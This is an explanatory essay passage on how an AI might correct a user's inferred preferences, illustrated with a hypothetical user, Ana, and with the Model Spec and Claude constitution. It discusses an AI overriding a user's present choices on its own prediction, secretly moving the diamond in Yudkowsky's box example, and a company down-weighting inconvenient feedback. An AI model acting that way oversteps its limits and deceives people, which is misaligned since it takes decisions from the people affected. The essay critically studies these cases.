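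Ana could reduce the problem by saying beforehand what kinds of influence she accepts. She might welcome reminders of her broken resolutions and evidence about life in the new city, but forbid flattery and any attempt to weaken her attachment to her sister. The AI would then have a judgement she made before it influenced her. But such instructions can also keep a person stuck with harmful preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, and whose therapy chatbot goes on encouraging them because it learned what he wanted at the start. Ana's instructions would therefore have to let her change her mind, and the AI would need some way to check that it had not caused the change itself.

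## How far should an AI correct, and when may it act on the result?

Even if Ana has said which kinds of influence she accepts, the AI must decide how much of her thinking to correct. It could take her preferences as they are, or replace them with what some moral theory recommends. Between these extremes, it could correct only her factual beliefs, make only the changes she endorses, or keep adjusting until her preferences are consistent. The table shows what it might conclude she wants.

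| How far the AI corrects | Giving to save a hundred lives | The job in another city | This payday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $12 | To move | To spend |
| Factual beliefs only | $12, unless she misunderstood what was at stake | To stay, unless she also wants the challenge | Perhaps to save, once she sees that "next month" never comes |
| What she endorses | Whatever she chooses after seeing both her offers | To stay, if she accepts the new forecast | To save, if she stands by her plan |
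| Until she is consistent | $1,000, or $12 with her offer for one life cut to 12 cents | No further change | To save, though she still discounts her old age |
| Towards an outside standard | A hundred times what she gives for one life | To move, if the standard is happiness alone | To save far more than $100 |

### Where to stop

An AI that corrects nothing is easy to check, because Ana can compare what it did with what she asked for. It also gives nobody else the power to decide what she really wants. But following requests to the letter can hurt people. In an example from Arbital, someone asks for the orange juice in the refrigerator without knowing it is poisoned. The AI also cannot follow all of Ana's choices when they conflict, as her plan to save conflicts with her spending.

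Bernheim and Rangel's standard is close to this position. It ranks options by a person's choices, but only where those choices agree, so it can't determine whether Ana should save. Bernheim's later work excludes choices based on a misunderstanding, which is closer to correcting factual beliefs.

To correct a factual belief, the AI needs evidence but doesn't need an opinion about what Ana should care about. These corrections can matter a great deal morally. *Towards Enhancing Moral Agency through Subjective Moral Debiasing* describes Justine, who believes in executing murderers and wrongly thinks that Iona is one. Sentencing Iona to death would violate Justine's own idea of justice, and Justine needs only the facts to see this.

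People can make other mistakes even when they know all the facts. In the same paper, Rachael opposes racial discrimination but hires by gut feeling. She chooses a white applicant, Katie, over an African-American one, Shauntel, although she would have chosen Shauntel if she hadn't known their races. Rachael may have all the facts about the applicants right, so an AI that corrected only factual errors would not change her decision. It also would not change Ana's $12 if she believed that every life counts equally and knew exactly what her money would do.

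An AI that relied on endorsement could point out the conflict to Rachael and let her decide again. A nudge also leaves people free to choose, but it changes how their options are presented, for example by putting fruit at the front of a cafeteria. Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves", but that phrase leaves open when people should do the judging. Ana might welcome a savings plan at the start of the month, resent it on payday and be glad of it a year later, partly because she has got used to living on less.

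The AI can reduce this problem by asking Ana about methods before asking about results. *Towards Enhancing Moral Agency* adapts an idea from Connie Rosati, in which an idealized person receives only the improvements that the actual person regards as authoritative. Ana might trust the judgement of a calmer and better-informed version of herself, but not that of a version with the greatest possible compassion or reverence for authority. If she says so in advance, the AI has less room to pick whichever improvement produces the answer it expects. She may still change her mind when she sees what her chosen method recommends.

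Consistency is attractive because inconsistent preferences waste money and lives, as when someone's donations save fewer people than the same money could. It also gives an AI that makes many decisions for Ana a single set of weights to use. Sometimes Ana can become consistent just by clarifying her preferences. If she has never considered how much equality matters to her compared with liberty, she can settle on a weight without giving up anything she believed. Removing a circular preference is harder, because the circle can be broken at any point and each break gives a different ranking, so the AI would have to choose a ranking for her.

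An AI can often help someone without correcting their preferences. For Arbital's diner, whose choices among three pizza toppings go in a circle, the AI could serve whichever topping the diner picks when all three are on offer, or the one they would enjoy most. It could also let them choose for themselves and only make sure the pizza isn't poisoned. It should not refuse to serve them until their choices are consistent, or give them green peppers because it has decided green peppers are best.

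An outside standard, such as equal weight for every life, can protect people who have no say in Ana's choices. The strangers her $12 might save would not accept her approval as a reason to value them so little. But if the AI raises her gift to meet that standard, the new amount is no longer evidence of what she wants. Someone also has to choose the standard, and an AI with millions of users could push all their giving in the same direction.

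An AI can refuse to do harm without rewriting the user's preferences. In discussing Fred's plan to kill Steve, Yudkowsky says he would not kill Steve in any case, because he need not help people in ways that conflict with his own ethics. He treats whether the killing would help Fred as a separate question. Likewise, an AI can decline a request on moral grounds and say so, without telling the user that they never really wanted it.

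Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition goes well beyond what a person would endorse today, since they might need years of education to see why they would want the result. But the person's own wishes, rather than an outside standard, control which changes count. He sets a much tighter limit for people helping a friend, who should stop once the friend says, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree." He sets this limit because he thinks people extrapolate each other's wishes unreliably and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good.

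He doesn't think the same precautions would suit a superintelligent AI. He imagines a genie that explains why Fred's wish is dangerous, then grants it when Fred orders the genie to stop arguing. He sees little moral difference between killing someone this way and shooting them. This is a reason for a powerful system to refuse a disastrous request, but it doesn't show that the system should carry out a different plan in Fred's name.

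### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky's measures of how extrapolation can go wrong help identify which corrections deserve caution. Spread is uncertainty about what the person would want, muddle is conflict among their wishes, and distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to their present self.

The main problem with correcting forecasts of happiness is that the same change affects people differently. Suppose the AI expects the move to raise Ana's happiness by 0.5 points because, of the people like her who moved, half gained 2 points and half lost 1. Being separated from her sister would lower her happiness by a further 1 point. Based on the average, she should stay, but if she is one of those who gain, she should go. The AI would mislead her if it gave only the average. It could show her both outcomes and look for a way to learn which is more likely for her, such as having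 her work in the new city for three months before she gives up her flat.

Present bias also varies between people, so the AI would learn much more from a year of Ana's plans and paydays than from an experimental average. With scope neglect, the variation is in how much she would give after thinking about it, which may depend on how she learns the facts.

Muddle is clearest when Ana's beliefs and actions conflict, as when she holds that every life counts equally but offers $10 and $12. Her wishes about saving are muddled too, since every month she wants to start the next month. Yudkowsky gives the example of a stubborn Fred who won't consider that the diamond might be in box B, won't discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would be indignant to find box A empty. No answer satisfies all his wishes. Ana would be in the same position if she refused to discuss her pension but would be furious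 to find herself poor at seventy-five. The AI can point out the conflict, but better predictions of her behaviour won't remove it.

Correcting errors in affective forecasting usually involves less muddle, because Ana's reasons can stay the same while her forecast changes. It also involves little distance, since she can understand "people who moved were less happy than they expected" in a minute. She also already says she wants to start saving. Giving $1,000 is further from what she would now recognize, and it might take a long argument to get her there. Removing all her pure time preference could be further still, since it might require her to live poorly now so that she can be rich in old age.

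A large change in behaviour does not always mean great distance. Yudkowsky counts Fred's rejection of his plan to kill Steve as a medium-distance result, because Fred would first have to lose his hatred. But he suspects that if people routinely altered their own minds, we could predict Fred's regret as easily as his disappointment at an empty box.

Yudkowsky wanted all three problems to count more against bringing something about than against preventing something. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all of it. Similarly, a rough prediction that Ana would regret selling her flat could justify urging her to wait, but not buying her another one.

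This rule works less well when waiting also closes off options. If Ana doesn't save $100 at 25, she can't later collect fifty years of growth on it. The AI then can't assume that waiting is the cautious choice, so it has to compare the harm from acting with the harm from waiting.

Yudkowsky thought that when an extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. Arbital adds that the AI should leave alone any matters on which people's extrapolated wishes don't agree. For example, it could protect people from being killed without deciding what they put on their pizza. Arbital also warns that coherent extrapolated volition is far too difficult a goal for anyone's first advanced AI, and recommends starting with a system that carries out limited tasks.

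### From a prediction to an action

After working out that Fred wants box B, a helper can still act in several ways. Yudkowsky mentions advising Fred to ask for box B, opening both boxes so he can look, handing him box B, destroying box A, secretly moving the diamond into box A, and letting him make his mistake so that he takes more care next time. These options all rely on the same conclusion about what Fred wants, but they leave him very different amounts of control. If the helper moves the diamond, Fred gets the box he asked for and the diamond he wanted, but he never learns that he guessed wrong.

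An AI that has inferred a corrected preference for Ana could inform her, ask her, set a default she can change, or override her.

Informing Ana leaves the decision with her. This suits factual errors, such as an overly optimistic forecast or a wrong idea of how savings grow. It can fail against present bias, because Ana may know about her broken resolutions and spend the money anyway. The AI can also steer her decision by selecting which facts to present, so it should include those that count against its own conclusion.

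Asking works better when the problem is muddle. The AI could show Ana her $10 and $12 side by side, give her reasons for and against changing them, and ask her to revise or keep them. But an AI that makes hundreds of small decisions a day can't ask her about each one. It could ask about a rule instead, such as whether to choose the charity that saves more people whenever the cost is the same.

With a changeable default, the AI might move $100 into Ana's savings each payday unless she cancels. This helps people who procrastinate, because saving no longer requires them to act. But it also makes Ana's silence weak evidence that she approves, since she may not have noticed the transfer, or may have put off cancelling it just as she used to put off saving. The AI should therefore get her agreement before the first transfer, tell her about each one and make them easy to stop.

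Overriding Ana means acting against what she is asking for now. If she earlier asked the AI to lock her savings away and ignore her on paydays, it would be following one of her instructions over another, and would need to know that she had understood the earlier one. If she never gave that instruction, the AI has only its own prediction that she would approve.

### How sure does the AI need to be?

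Suppose the AI thinks the probability that its correction is right is p. Acting on it gains Ana G if it is right and costs her L if it is wrong. On average, acting is better for her than doing nothing when:

p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L ÷ (G + L)

On the earlier figures, saving $100 this payday leaves Ana 115 − 100 = 15 units better off if setting β to 1 is the right correction, and 100 − 81 = 19 units worse off if her payday preferences are the ones that count. To put the money in a pension she can't touch, the AI needs to be more than about 56 percent sure, or 19 ÷ (15 + 19), that the correction is right.

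If she can withdraw the money at any time, a mistake might cause her only 1 unit of bother, and the AI would need to be just over 6 percent sure. That figure is too low, because present bias may also lead her to withdraw money she would have been glad to have saved. If this halves the expected gain to 7.5, the figure rises to about 12 percent. If a mistake would instead do nineteen times as much harm as a success would do good, the AI needs to be 95 percent sure.

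These low figures for reversible actions would allow a great deal of meddling, because the formula ignores how much Ana minds someone else deciding for her. Suppose she minds by an amount c whether or not the decision turns out well. The condition becomes:

p > (L + c) ÷ (G + L)

With G at 15, L at 1 and c at 8, the AI needs to be more than 56 percent sure, even though Ana could easily take the money back. If c is 15 or more, no level of confidence is enough. Informing Ana or asking her has a much lower c, so the AI has a reason to prefer these options whenever she is available and the decision can wait.

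Favoring reversible choices can also justify too much intervention. Tom, who wrote that he would rather die than live with a colostomy, could form a new opinion after the operation but not after his death. An AI that cared only about keeping his options open would always recommend operating, and the same reasoning would justify overriding every refusal of life-saving treatment. If such refusals are to count at all, some have to count even though death is irreversible. The case for questioning Tom's statement therefore depends on evidence that he misunderstood life with a colostomy, and not just on the finality of death.

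Effects on other people also matter. If the AI cut Ana's $12 to a few cents to make her consistent, most of the harm would fall on strangers, so her own gains and losses can't settle the question. If she asked it to divide a city's emergency budget, it should not carry over the weak response to numbers it had seen in her private giving, because the residents have claims of their own. An outside standard such as equal weight for every life is much easier to defend there, but its authority would come from the law or the city's rules, not from a theory about what Ana really wants.

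### Corrections that nobody sees

Ana can't object to a correction that developers made while training the model, as she could to a bank transfer. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask whether developers should correct human feedback for behavioural effects at all. Correcting for these effects seems to require a model in which they hide people's "true" values, and Conitzer and colleagues question whether such values correspond to anything real.

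A correction might remove valuable information. McElfresh and others found that people can become indecisive when their answers about which of two patients should receive a kidney have moral consequences. A developer might treat this hesitation as noise and train the model on a confident answer. But the hesitation could show that both patients have strong claims, and a model that had learned this would leave such a choice to people.

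Finally, they ask whether someone could use corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. Suppose many raters mark down answers that encourage users to keep chatting late into the night. A company that profits from long conversations could say the raters were overreacting to a few vivid cases and give their ratings less weight. This explanation would sound scientific, and users would never learn what the raters had said. Scope neglect is especially easy to misuse because a critic can accuse the same person of caring too little about many people or too much about one.

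Giving biased judgements less weight also gives some people less say than others. Conitzer and colleagues describe the democratic principle of anonymity, under which swapping two voters' ballots doesn't change the result. They accept that developers might have reasons to depart from it, such as differences in raters' experience, and they leave open whether democratic norms should apply to AI training. Developers who do depart from it could limit abuse by publishing their list of corrections before collecting ratings, keeping the original ratings, and reporting how the model behaves with and without the corrections.

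Horter and colleagues trained a model to give suspected biases less weight. They admit that letting a language model overrule explicit feedback risks paternalism, but say they reinterpret feedback only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that people often accept a model's answers with little questioning, so developers should not pass human biases on to it without thinking.

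This defence works well for one of their own examples. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be true, whatever a person values, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

The defence is weaker for the patterns in Ana's choices. Horter and colleagues also list hyperbolic discounting and scope insensitivity among the biases that can distort feedback. Experiments establish that people respond weakly to numbers and treat the present differently from the future. Whether that is irrational depends on what the person is trying to do, and these experiments seldom settle it. The point about trusting users also counts against correction, because people who rarely question a model would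 accept a mistaken correction as readily as a human bias.

### OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its GPT models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI rebuilt it on five values: following what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting human agency and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

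*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new Spec that deals directly with idealized preferences. In it, OpenAI rejects two kinds of model. One follows instructions only literally, or aims at immediate approval, and fails people in situations they did not foresee. The other "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and puts its own judgement in place of theirs. OpenAI therefore wants GPT to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or more time to think. For example, a user might regret sending an angry email, or realize that a harder choice fits their deeper commitments better. GPT can raise these points, but should not treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made".

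This is close to the endorsement position, and the usual methods are informing and asking. On payday, GPT could remind Ana of her plan and ask whether she still wanted to spend the money. It should not move the money into savings just because it predicts that she will eventually be grateful. OpenAI is also wary of giving its models an outside standard to pursue. To protect human autonomy, its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for the models to pursue on their own.

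Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complains that in many of the new examples several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The angry email is an easy case, because the user loses little by waiting an hour and most people can imagine being glad they did. Ana's $12 is harder, because after an hour's thought she might raise it, keep it or decide that $10 for one life was too much.

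Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it to train them. Under this constitution, Claude should care about users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and should not serve short-term impulses at the expense of long-term interests. Whether a user's reliance on Claude is acceptable depends partly on whether they would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, while another person may have said they want to improve. Anthropic also regards paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean towards respecting their choice.

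Both companies' guidance would allow a model to remind Ana of her savings plan, and Anthropic's concern with short-term impulses applies well to present bias. It helps less with pure time preference, because concern for her long-term interests doesn't determine how much weight her life at seventy-five should get if she has thought about that life and cares less about it. A model could tell her that she is probably too hopeful about how happy the new city will make her, but flourishing includes more than happiness, so she might still be better off moving.

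Scope neglect is the least settled of the three. The strangers' lives are not part of Ana's own wellbeing, and the passages on human intent and on reflection don't specify how many times more a hundred lives should count than one. They also don't specify how long she would reflect or what she would read or hear in that time. She might settle on $40 after five minutes with her two offers and on $1,000 after a month of moral philosophy, and a model could record either figure as what she would want on reflection.
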